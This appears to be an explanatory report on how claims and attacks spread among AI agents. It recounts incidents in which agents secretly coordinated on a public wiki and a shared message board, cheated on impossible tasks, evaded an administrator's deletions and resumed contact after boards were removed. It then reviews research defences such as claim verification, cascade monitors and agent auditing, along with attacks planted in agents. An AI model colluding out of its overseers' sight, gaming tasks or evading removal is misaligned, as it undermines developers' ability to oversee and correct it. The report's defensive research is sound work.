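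Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This made the investigation itself a chain through which bias could spread. Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught some of its errors and expect that others remain. Their message counts are therefore more reliable than their explanations of why agents acted as they did.

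### The German wiki

A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI agents had done something similar on the public internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, mostly on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki. The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each, and many received questions that others had already answered. They shared answers, data and techniques. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

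TechSpot gives lower totals of 14,666 edits and 3,103 names for the published dataset. Neither name total is a count of agents, because agents chose their own names and could have used more than one.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They began to address each other directly only in this second phase. Activity stopped on 22 June, the day after people at OpenAI seem to have first visited the site, and resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

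A human administrator had been trying to clear the pages from the wiki. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports about 100 deletions and about 400 new pages a day. One agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages alphabetically and made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ.

Deleting a page prevents future exposure but has no effect on agents that have already read it, so it isn't equivalent to recovery in the spread equations. Any of those agents can post the content again, there or elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites and were active before and after the period first described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding other sites.

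### The shared store as a hub

If 1,200 agents can all write to a store and read from it, each can reach the other 1,199, which gives about 1.44 million possible directed edges. A design diagram of the July experiment would have shown no edges between agents. Drawing the store as a node reduces the total to 2,400 edges, one in and one out for each agent, and makes the graph a two-way star with the store, rather than a model, as its hub.

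This hub keeps whatever agents post and returns it word for word, whereas an orchestrator may reject a report, reword it or weigh it against others. The posted text can't drift as it would in a chain of paraphrases, although agents may reword it in new posts. The hub also can't assess or resist a claim, so it gives no protection against a bad one unless somebody deletes the post.

The board also outlasted many of the agents that built it. After 13 July, a new set of agents found it and started signing messages the way the first set had.

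The 1.44 million edges are an upper limit, because an agent can read only part of a large store. The July board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If each of the 1,200 agents had read 500 of them (an invented figure), the average message would have had about ten readers. Some messages must have had many more readers, and which ones depended on how agents searched.

The board began as something like a group chat, where every agent looked through the same list. One agent later created a mailbox for itself because the main list had become too long, and about 25,000 messages on the board were addressed to particular agents. The board came to include many conversations that looked private but that anyone could still read. A single adjacency matrix for the whole period would hide this change.

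If agents are connected only through the store, removing it separates them all. In practice, the separation didn't last. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased an earlier message board. The next recorded runs started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents were writing to each other again. Removing a store closes one route, but the agents will look for another if they still have the same tasks and access. Tencent's audit of testing software found other routes that nobody had planned.

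### Influence or common cause

About six hours after that first new board appeared, an agent that didn't know about it set up another, which became the main board. This is a clear case of agents behaving similarly without one influencing the other. Both ran in the same experiment, faced the same kind of obstacle and had the same idea.

The founder of the main board then made the opposite mistake. When other agents began to post, it concluded that many of them had discovered messaging at the same time. According to Wijk and colleagues, it hadn't fully understood that its own messages had inspired the others.

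Mailboxes spread through copying and, probably, independent invention. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first, and described it in its reasoning as a new convention. About eight hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within minutes another agent had looked at it and explicitly copied the idea. Only the agents' reasoning shows that the second mailbox was probably a separate invention. Judged by their names alone, the mailboxes would seem to form a single chain of copying.

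Selection can produce the same illusion in statistics. Suppose that, whatever they read, 80% of agents with impossible tasks cheat and 10% of other agents do. If 75% of the agents on a board have impossible tasks, but only 20% of those elsewhere do, then 62.5% of agents on the board will cheat, compared with 24% elsewhere. The board seems to raise cheating by 38.5 percentage points, though it has no effect in this example. The July board could easily have had this problem, because impossible tasks usually led agents to it.

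Two agents on the wiki that gave the same correct answer might have looked it up separately. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying if agents are unlikely to make it independently. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so an investigator would have to measure how often isolated copies make that particular mistake. If 2% do, and 40% of otherwise similar agents make it after reading a page that contains it, then the page caused about 95% of the mistakes among the agents that read it.

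Training is another possible common cause. Agents on the July board started their messages with "zz", and *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to the wiki. That is plausible, since some wiki pages began with ZZZ, but the habit could have arisen in several ways. The July agents might have read older messages that used the prefix. Training might have rewarded agents for using it, building the habit into the model's weights. Or the agents might have thought of it independently, because names starting with "zz" are easy to find at the end of a long list.

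Willison suggests a similar explanation for how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, might have taught the model where to look. If so, an agent that had read no messages could still have behaved as though another agent had given it a tip. An OpenAI researcher also told the July investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why so many of them helped each other.

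### Records that would separate them

Each of the three episodes left different records:

| Record | Moltbook | July board | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents posted | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for some deleted pages |
| What agents read | Only where they replied | Mostly, through transcripts | Requests for pages |
| Agents' reasoning | No | Yes | No |
| Similar agents that had no contact with the store | No | No | No |

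To show that a message influenced an agent, an investigator must first establish that the agent read it before acting. The wiki's logs include 380,901 requests in June from addresses that OpenAI lists for its page-reading tool, often within minutes of a new post. These requests are strong evidence that agents saw the posts, but they don't show what the agents did with the information.

The July transcripts are much better, because they show an agent reading a message, reasoning about it and then acting. Even so, an agent that mentions a message might have done the same thing without it. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments never used the board. Their transcripts, the missing record in the last row of the table, would show how often agents with the same model, kind of task and budget tried to cheat or attack outside systems on their own. The investigators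 couldn't make this comparison because their transcripts came from searches for contact with the board or signs of the intrusion.

Matching agents in this way would still leave some doubt, since those that found the board might have been more persistent to begin with. A developer could remove that doubt in a planned test by hiding a harmless message from a randomly chosen half of the agents. After an incident, the closest equivalent is a replay, in which the developer restores an agent's context to just before it read the message, then runs it many times with the message and many times without. If the agent joins a project in 85 of 100 runs with the message and 30 of 100 without it, the message raised the chance by about 55 percentage points.

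A replay requires the exact model, the full context and the results of any tools the agent used. The July investigators couldn't run one on the main model involved because they had no access to it, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The records also have to be kept where the agents can't alter them, since a replay based on a falsified tool result would test a situation that never occurred.

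Replaying every handoff would be impractical with 70,000 messages and files. It would take less work for the store to add a random code to each message it delivers, with a different code for each reader. If one of these codes appears in a later post, the text almost certainly came from that reader's copy, because two agents wouldn't invent the same code. This method would miss any agent that reworded the message and left out the code, so it would give a minimum for how far the text had spread.

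## Tests of ways to limit spread

Tracing a claim after an incident shows where it went, but only after agents have acted on it. To limit the spread of the next claim, a developer can change the edges between agents, lower the adoption probability β, raise the recovery rate δ or, if checking every agent is impractical, choose carefully which ones to check. Researchers have tried all four, mostly on teams of three to six agents.

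### Changing the edges

Shen and colleagues found that networks of intermediate density gave the most accurate answers. Because a fixed density treats all agents alike, they also built EIB-Learner, a program that designs a new network for each question.

EIB-Learner turns each agent's role and the question into a list of numbers. Two graph neural networks, programs that pass these numbers along a graph's edges, then simulate a discussion among the agents. One uses a chain, where errors spread least in the researchers' earlier tests, and the other uses a complete graph, where correct answers spread most. Each network scores every pair of agents from 0 to 1 for how useful a link between them would be.

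EIB-Learner then averages the two scores, with weights that depend on the question. If a pair of agents scores 0.2 on the chain and 0.8 on the complete graph, and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the two are linked with probability 0.65. EIB-Learner samples a network from these probabilities, and agents running GPT-4o use it to answer the question. Training raises the probability of networks that lead to right answers.

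On six sets of reasoning and coding questions, the resulting networks averaged 91.4% accuracy, random networks 85.3% and complete graphs 82.2%. G-Designer, an earlier program that also designs networks, reached 90.0%, so most of the gain over random and complete networks comes from designing the network, rather than from the newer method. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in one agent, accuracy fell by 1.24% in the designed networks and by up to 11.8% in simple networks such as chains and trees.

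Chains did poorly here, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier test, where the chain resisted planted errors best. The two tests used different models and measures, so they don't show whether a sparse network is safer. The training rewarded only correct answers, so any resistance to attack is a by-product.

### Lowering the adoption probability

Xie and colleagues left the edges alone and built a layer of software that reads each message before delivery. It works in four steps:

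1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims, such as "the warranty lasts five years".
2. A small language model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. If the record supports the claim, the claim can pass. If the record contradicts it, the layer blocks it. Otherwise, the claim counts as uncertain.
3. Depending on the setting, the layer either tags an uncertain claim as unverified or looks for evidence and asks GPT-4o-mini to judge it. A claim that turns out to be true joins the record, and one that turns out to be false gets blocked. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the claim passes with a tag but stays out of the record.
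4. If the layer has blocked any claim, the whole message goes back to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer drops the contradicted claims and delivers the rest.

The researchers tested three settings of the layer and three other defences on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph:

| Defence | Final result free of the planted claim | Also usable | Tokens per usable, clean result | Seconds |
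|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tracking, uncertain claims only tagged | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, uncertain claims from hubs verified | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail, a filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| A guard that blocks improper handoffs | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

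Xie and colleagues report that the layer prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. This figure is an average over frameworks and kinds of attack, and a third of the attacks were plainly stated claims, which failed about 90% of the time even without a defence. Disguised claims were a harder test, succeeding about 98% of the time in separate runs without a defence. Under the layer's three settings, they succeeded 14%, 10% and 7% of the time. In the worst case, one kind of disguised claim in LangGraph still succeeded in 42% of runs when the layer only tagged uncertain claims.

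These reductions are large, but the layer used roughly three to eight times as many tokens as runs without any defence in a related test, which averaged about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. The researchers also built the knowledge base that the verification step relied on. A company's own records may not cover the claims its agents make, so more claims would pass with only a tag. If a false claim entered the confirmed record, the layer would start sending back true claims that contradict it.

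### Raising the recovery rate

The layer seems to work mainly by preventing agents from adopting false claims. In the fits by Xie and colleagues, when uncertain claims were only tagged, the adoption rate β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen. The recovery rate δ fell to zero, from 0.08 and 0.10 respectively, although sending a message back with evidence should raise δ by making the message's author drop the false claim. However, there is little recovery to measure when few agents adopt the claim.

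The growth condition still holds when δ is zero. In LangGraph, the fitted values imply that a small seed grows by about 12% per round. Final adoption fell from 80% to 18% partly because the runs were short, so a team that worked for many more rounds might lose much of this protection.

Blocking was essential to the defence. When the researchers removed the step that blocks claims and sends messages back, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the planted claim, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The system still used nearly five times as many tokens as an undefended one because it was still detecting false claims.

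This is a problem for defences that only raise an alarm. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches for cascades while agents are running. After each turn, the system estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, memory, tools and actions, then combines them into one matrix of influence.

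The system tracks the matrix's two largest singular values, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, which measure the strength of its two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

g = 1 − λ<sub>2</sub>/λ<sub>1</sub>

A shrinking gap, g, between λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> means that influence no longer follows one dominant pattern. CASPIAN raises a warning when the gap shrinks while λ<sub>1</sub> and the sum of the two values grow. It confirms the cascade at once if a strong enough path connects the agents and the change is either abrupt or spread over several channels. Otherwise, it waits about 1/g turns to see whether the warning persists. If λ<sub>1</sub> is 1 and λ<sub>2</sub> is 0.8, for instance, the gap is 0.2 and the wait is about five turns.

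In the published formula, CASPIAN divides each matrix entry by the square root of the product of the sender's outgoing influence and the receiver's incoming influence before calculating λ<sub>1</sub>. If those are the matrix's row and column totals, the division fixes λ<sub>1</sub> at almost exactly 1, whatever the agents do, and the warning depends almost entirely on λ<sub>2</sub>. Yet a version that used only λ<sub>1</sub> still distinguished attacks from normal runs fairly well, so the software may scale the matrix differently from the published formula.

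CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks overall when its threshold was set so that 5% of normal runs caused a false alarm. In AutoGen it detected 87%, while the best competing method that could work during a run detected 65%. But the test set contained more than three attacks for every normal run. If only one run in 100 contained an attack, 1,000 runs would produce about eight correct alarms and 50 false ones.

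CASPIAN also tries to identify three roles in a cascade. The origin is the agent with the strongest outgoing influence when the warning begins. The amplifier sends out the most influence relative to what it receives, and the bridge both receives and passes on a lot of influence. CASPIAN identified the origin correctly in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and test set, but got all three roles right in only 33% to 51%. A developer could reasonably use it to decide which agent to check first, but not to disconnect agents automatically.

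Its measure can also show influence where there is only a common cause, the problem that complicated the message-board investigations. Venkatesh and colleagues measured detection and tracing but did not measure whether acting on the alarms reduced spread. An alarm that comes after several turns may be too late in a small mesh, where an error can reach every model almost at once.

### Choosing which agents to check

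The hub-only setting of the claim-tracking layer verifies uncertain claims only if they come from agents that combine, summarise or decide. It achieved about 70% of the improvement that full verification made over no verification, and used about a quarter of the extra tokens. That looks like good evidence for concentrating verification on hubs.

The effects of verifying only the hub's claims varied by framework. In LangGraph, where the agents form a star, it used about as many tokens as verifying everything, presumably because most claims went through the hub. In AutoGen, where they form a mesh, it used about as many as verifying nothing. Token use was clearly between the two only in MetaGPT, where checking the hub raised the share of results free of the planted claim by at most about three percentage points. The share of MetaGPT results that were both free of the claim and usable rose by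 nine points for one kind of disguised claim but fell by five for the other. Nearly all of the average gain across frameworks came from one kind of attack in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues didn't compare hubs with an equal number of randomly chosen agents, so their results can't separate the benefit of checking hubs from the benefit of checking more agents.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, did make that comparison. Their system adds up each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness, all scaled by the size of the network, and audits the 30% of agents with the highest totals. Three small models, drawn at random from a pool, each decide whether to pass the agent's output. If any of them rejects it, a panel of larger models votes on it. If the panel also rejects the output, the system works back through the agents that fed into it, but it doesn't check those agents when an output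 passes.

In tests with six workers, one of them malicious, attacks cut accuracy by an average of 21.4 points and MAS-Shield restored 19.8. The comparison with random choice used common-sense questions:

| Network | Attack, no audits | Random agents audited | Highest-scoring agents audited | All agents audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Tree | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
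| Chain | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Cycle | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Complete graph | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

Choosing which agents to audit by score gained 5.1 points over choosing at random in the star, about 2.9 in the tree and the chain, and almost nothing in the cycle and the complete graph. Every agent in those last two networks has the same score, so choosing by score is the same as choosing at random. The 0.3-point difference in the cycle is therefore probably noise, and the larger gains are probably real. Random auditing still restored most of the lost accuracy in every network, so auditing at all mattered much more than how the agents were chosen.

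The three scores also overlap. An agent with many neighbours has a high degree. It tends to have high closeness because those neighbours are one step away, and high betweenness because it often lies on the shortest routes between them. In a two-way star, any of the three measures would pick the hub. Adding the scores gives the same advantage extra weight but provides little new information. Wang and colleagues don't report how well a single measure would have done.

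In the printer example, with edges treated as two-way, the pair with the highest summed score is the Planner and the Summariser. With β at 0.5 and errors equally likely to start anywhere, auditing these two would catch at most 42% of errors, compared with the 66% calculated earlier for the Summariser and the Reviewer. Summing gives two neighbouring agents credit for the same central position, and auditing only those two leaves errors by the Workers and the Reviewer unchecked.

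### The comparison with vaccination

Epidemiologists call the same idea targeted immunisation. In 2002, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied networks in which a few members have very many contacts. They showed that vaccinating the best-connected members can stop an epidemic with far fewer doses than vaccinating at random, which may have to reach nearly everyone.

In the earlier example of 100 agents, ten hubs had 32 contacts each and the rest had two. An infected agent caused about 8.5 new infections per cycle. Protecting a random share g of the agents lowers this number to 8.5(1 − g). If infected agents recover after one cycle, growth stops when the number falls to 1, which requires protecting about 88 randomly chosen agents. Protecting only the ten hubs lowers it to about 0.3.

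The benefit of choosing which agent to protect depends on how unevenly the agents are connected. In a two-way star of six agents, making the hub immune lowers the spectral radius from 2.24 to 0, while making a leaf immune lowers it only to 2. In a complete graph of six agents, making any agent immune lowers it from 5 to 4. MAS-Shield's gains over random choice follow the same pattern.

Checking an agent differs from vaccinating a person in two ways. A vaccine dose costs about the same for everybody, but checking a hub costs more than checking other agents because a hub handles more text, as the LangGraph token counts suggest. The auditor that does the checking is also another model that an attacker might control, whereas a vaccinated person doesn't become a new source of infection.

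### Whether a defence works in other systems

The researchers who developed most of these defences also chose the systems and attacks used to test them. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test with 1,356 cases that combine 28 attacks with tasks in maths, coding, science and medicine. It covers six systems, including MetaGPT, AutoGen and CAMEL. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its role description or the messages between agents, and are meant to redirect the system, spoil its work or extract private information.

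To measure spread, the researchers combine the success rates of attacks that start at different agents, and give more weight to agents far from the final output:

PVI = Σ<sub>i</sub> (L<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> L<sub>j</sub>) × ASR<sub>i</sub>

PVI stands for Propagation Vulnerability Index. L<sub>i</sub> is the number of steps from agent i to the final output, and ASR<sub>i</sub> is the attack's success rate from that agent. If attacks succeed 60%, 30% and 10% of the time from one, two and three steps away, the PVI is 25%, while the plain average is 33%. The PVI is lower because these attacks succeed less often from farther away.

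In a preliminary experiment, An and colleagues kept the network's shape fixed and changed only the agents' role descriptions. One attack then went from almost always succeeding to mostly failing. A developer who copies a network that did well in someone else's test may therefore not get the same protection.

They also report that defences developed in simplified settings often fail in more realistic systems, and that narrow ones sometimes make attacks worse. This is a good reason to doubt that the percentages for claim tracking or MAS-Shield would hold in other systems. But their tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, so they are weaker evidence of how current models would respond to the same defences.

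### When safety stops the work

A system can avoid passing on false claims by refusing every message, and the message filter and handoff guard that Xie and colleagues tested came close to doing this. They kept the planted claim out of the final result in 79% and 76% of runs, respectively, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced a result that was also usable. Against one kind of disguised claim in AutoGen, the filter kept the claim out in 89% of runs, but no run produced a result that was also usable. The comparison may be unfair to both methods, because the filter judges whole messages and the guard judges only handoffs, so neither can remove one bad claim and keep the rest.

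*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) similarly found that measures that made agents less likely to spread malicious instructions also tended to make them worse at cooperating on legitimate ones. An agent that has become more cautious about unusual requests may refuse a useful one from another agent.

Even a low false-alarm rate can matter in a long job. Without an attack, MAS-Shield's small models alone wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of outputs, and the vote by larger models reduced this to between 2% and 3%. If false alarms at this lower rate are independent, a job with ten audits has roughly a one in four chance of at least one wrongful rejection. The audits added 14% to running time without an attack and 26% during one, while ordinary majority voting added 48% and 47%, respectively. The advertised saving of over 70% in extra time applies only without an attack, and the saving falls to about 45%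 during one.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can adapt to it, so a test with fixed attacks tends to make the defence look stronger than it is. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to defeat their own warning against self-copying instructions. Few of the other defences have undergone a similar test.

Wang and colleagues tested a malicious worker cooperating with a malicious auditor. With a single compromised judge, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, compared with 65% to 69% under attack without a judge. Accuracy with MAS-Shield stayed between 88% and 91%, because the attacker couldn't predict which auditors the system would choose, and an objection from one honest auditor was enough to bring in the larger panel.

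Its security calculation covers only dishonest auditors, though. If 30% of a large pool are malicious, four randomly drawn auditors will all be malicious less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that an honest auditor always recognises a bad output, but copies of one model tend to miss the same ones. If three copies miss the same 20% of bad outputs, drawing three auditors gives no more protection than drawing one. The small auditors in the main tests all ran on Qwen-3-14B, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attacks might get past all of them.

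Xie and colleagues explicitly left out attackers that respond to what the layer does, and Venkatesh and colleagues leave attacks designed to avoid CASPIAN to future work. An and colleagues selected attacks that succeeded against several systems, not ones tailored to a particular defence. Shen and colleagues attacked one agent and did not report trying to find the most damaging target in each network. Their method aims to give reliable agents many links, which helps correct answers spread but would also make those agents the most valuable targets.
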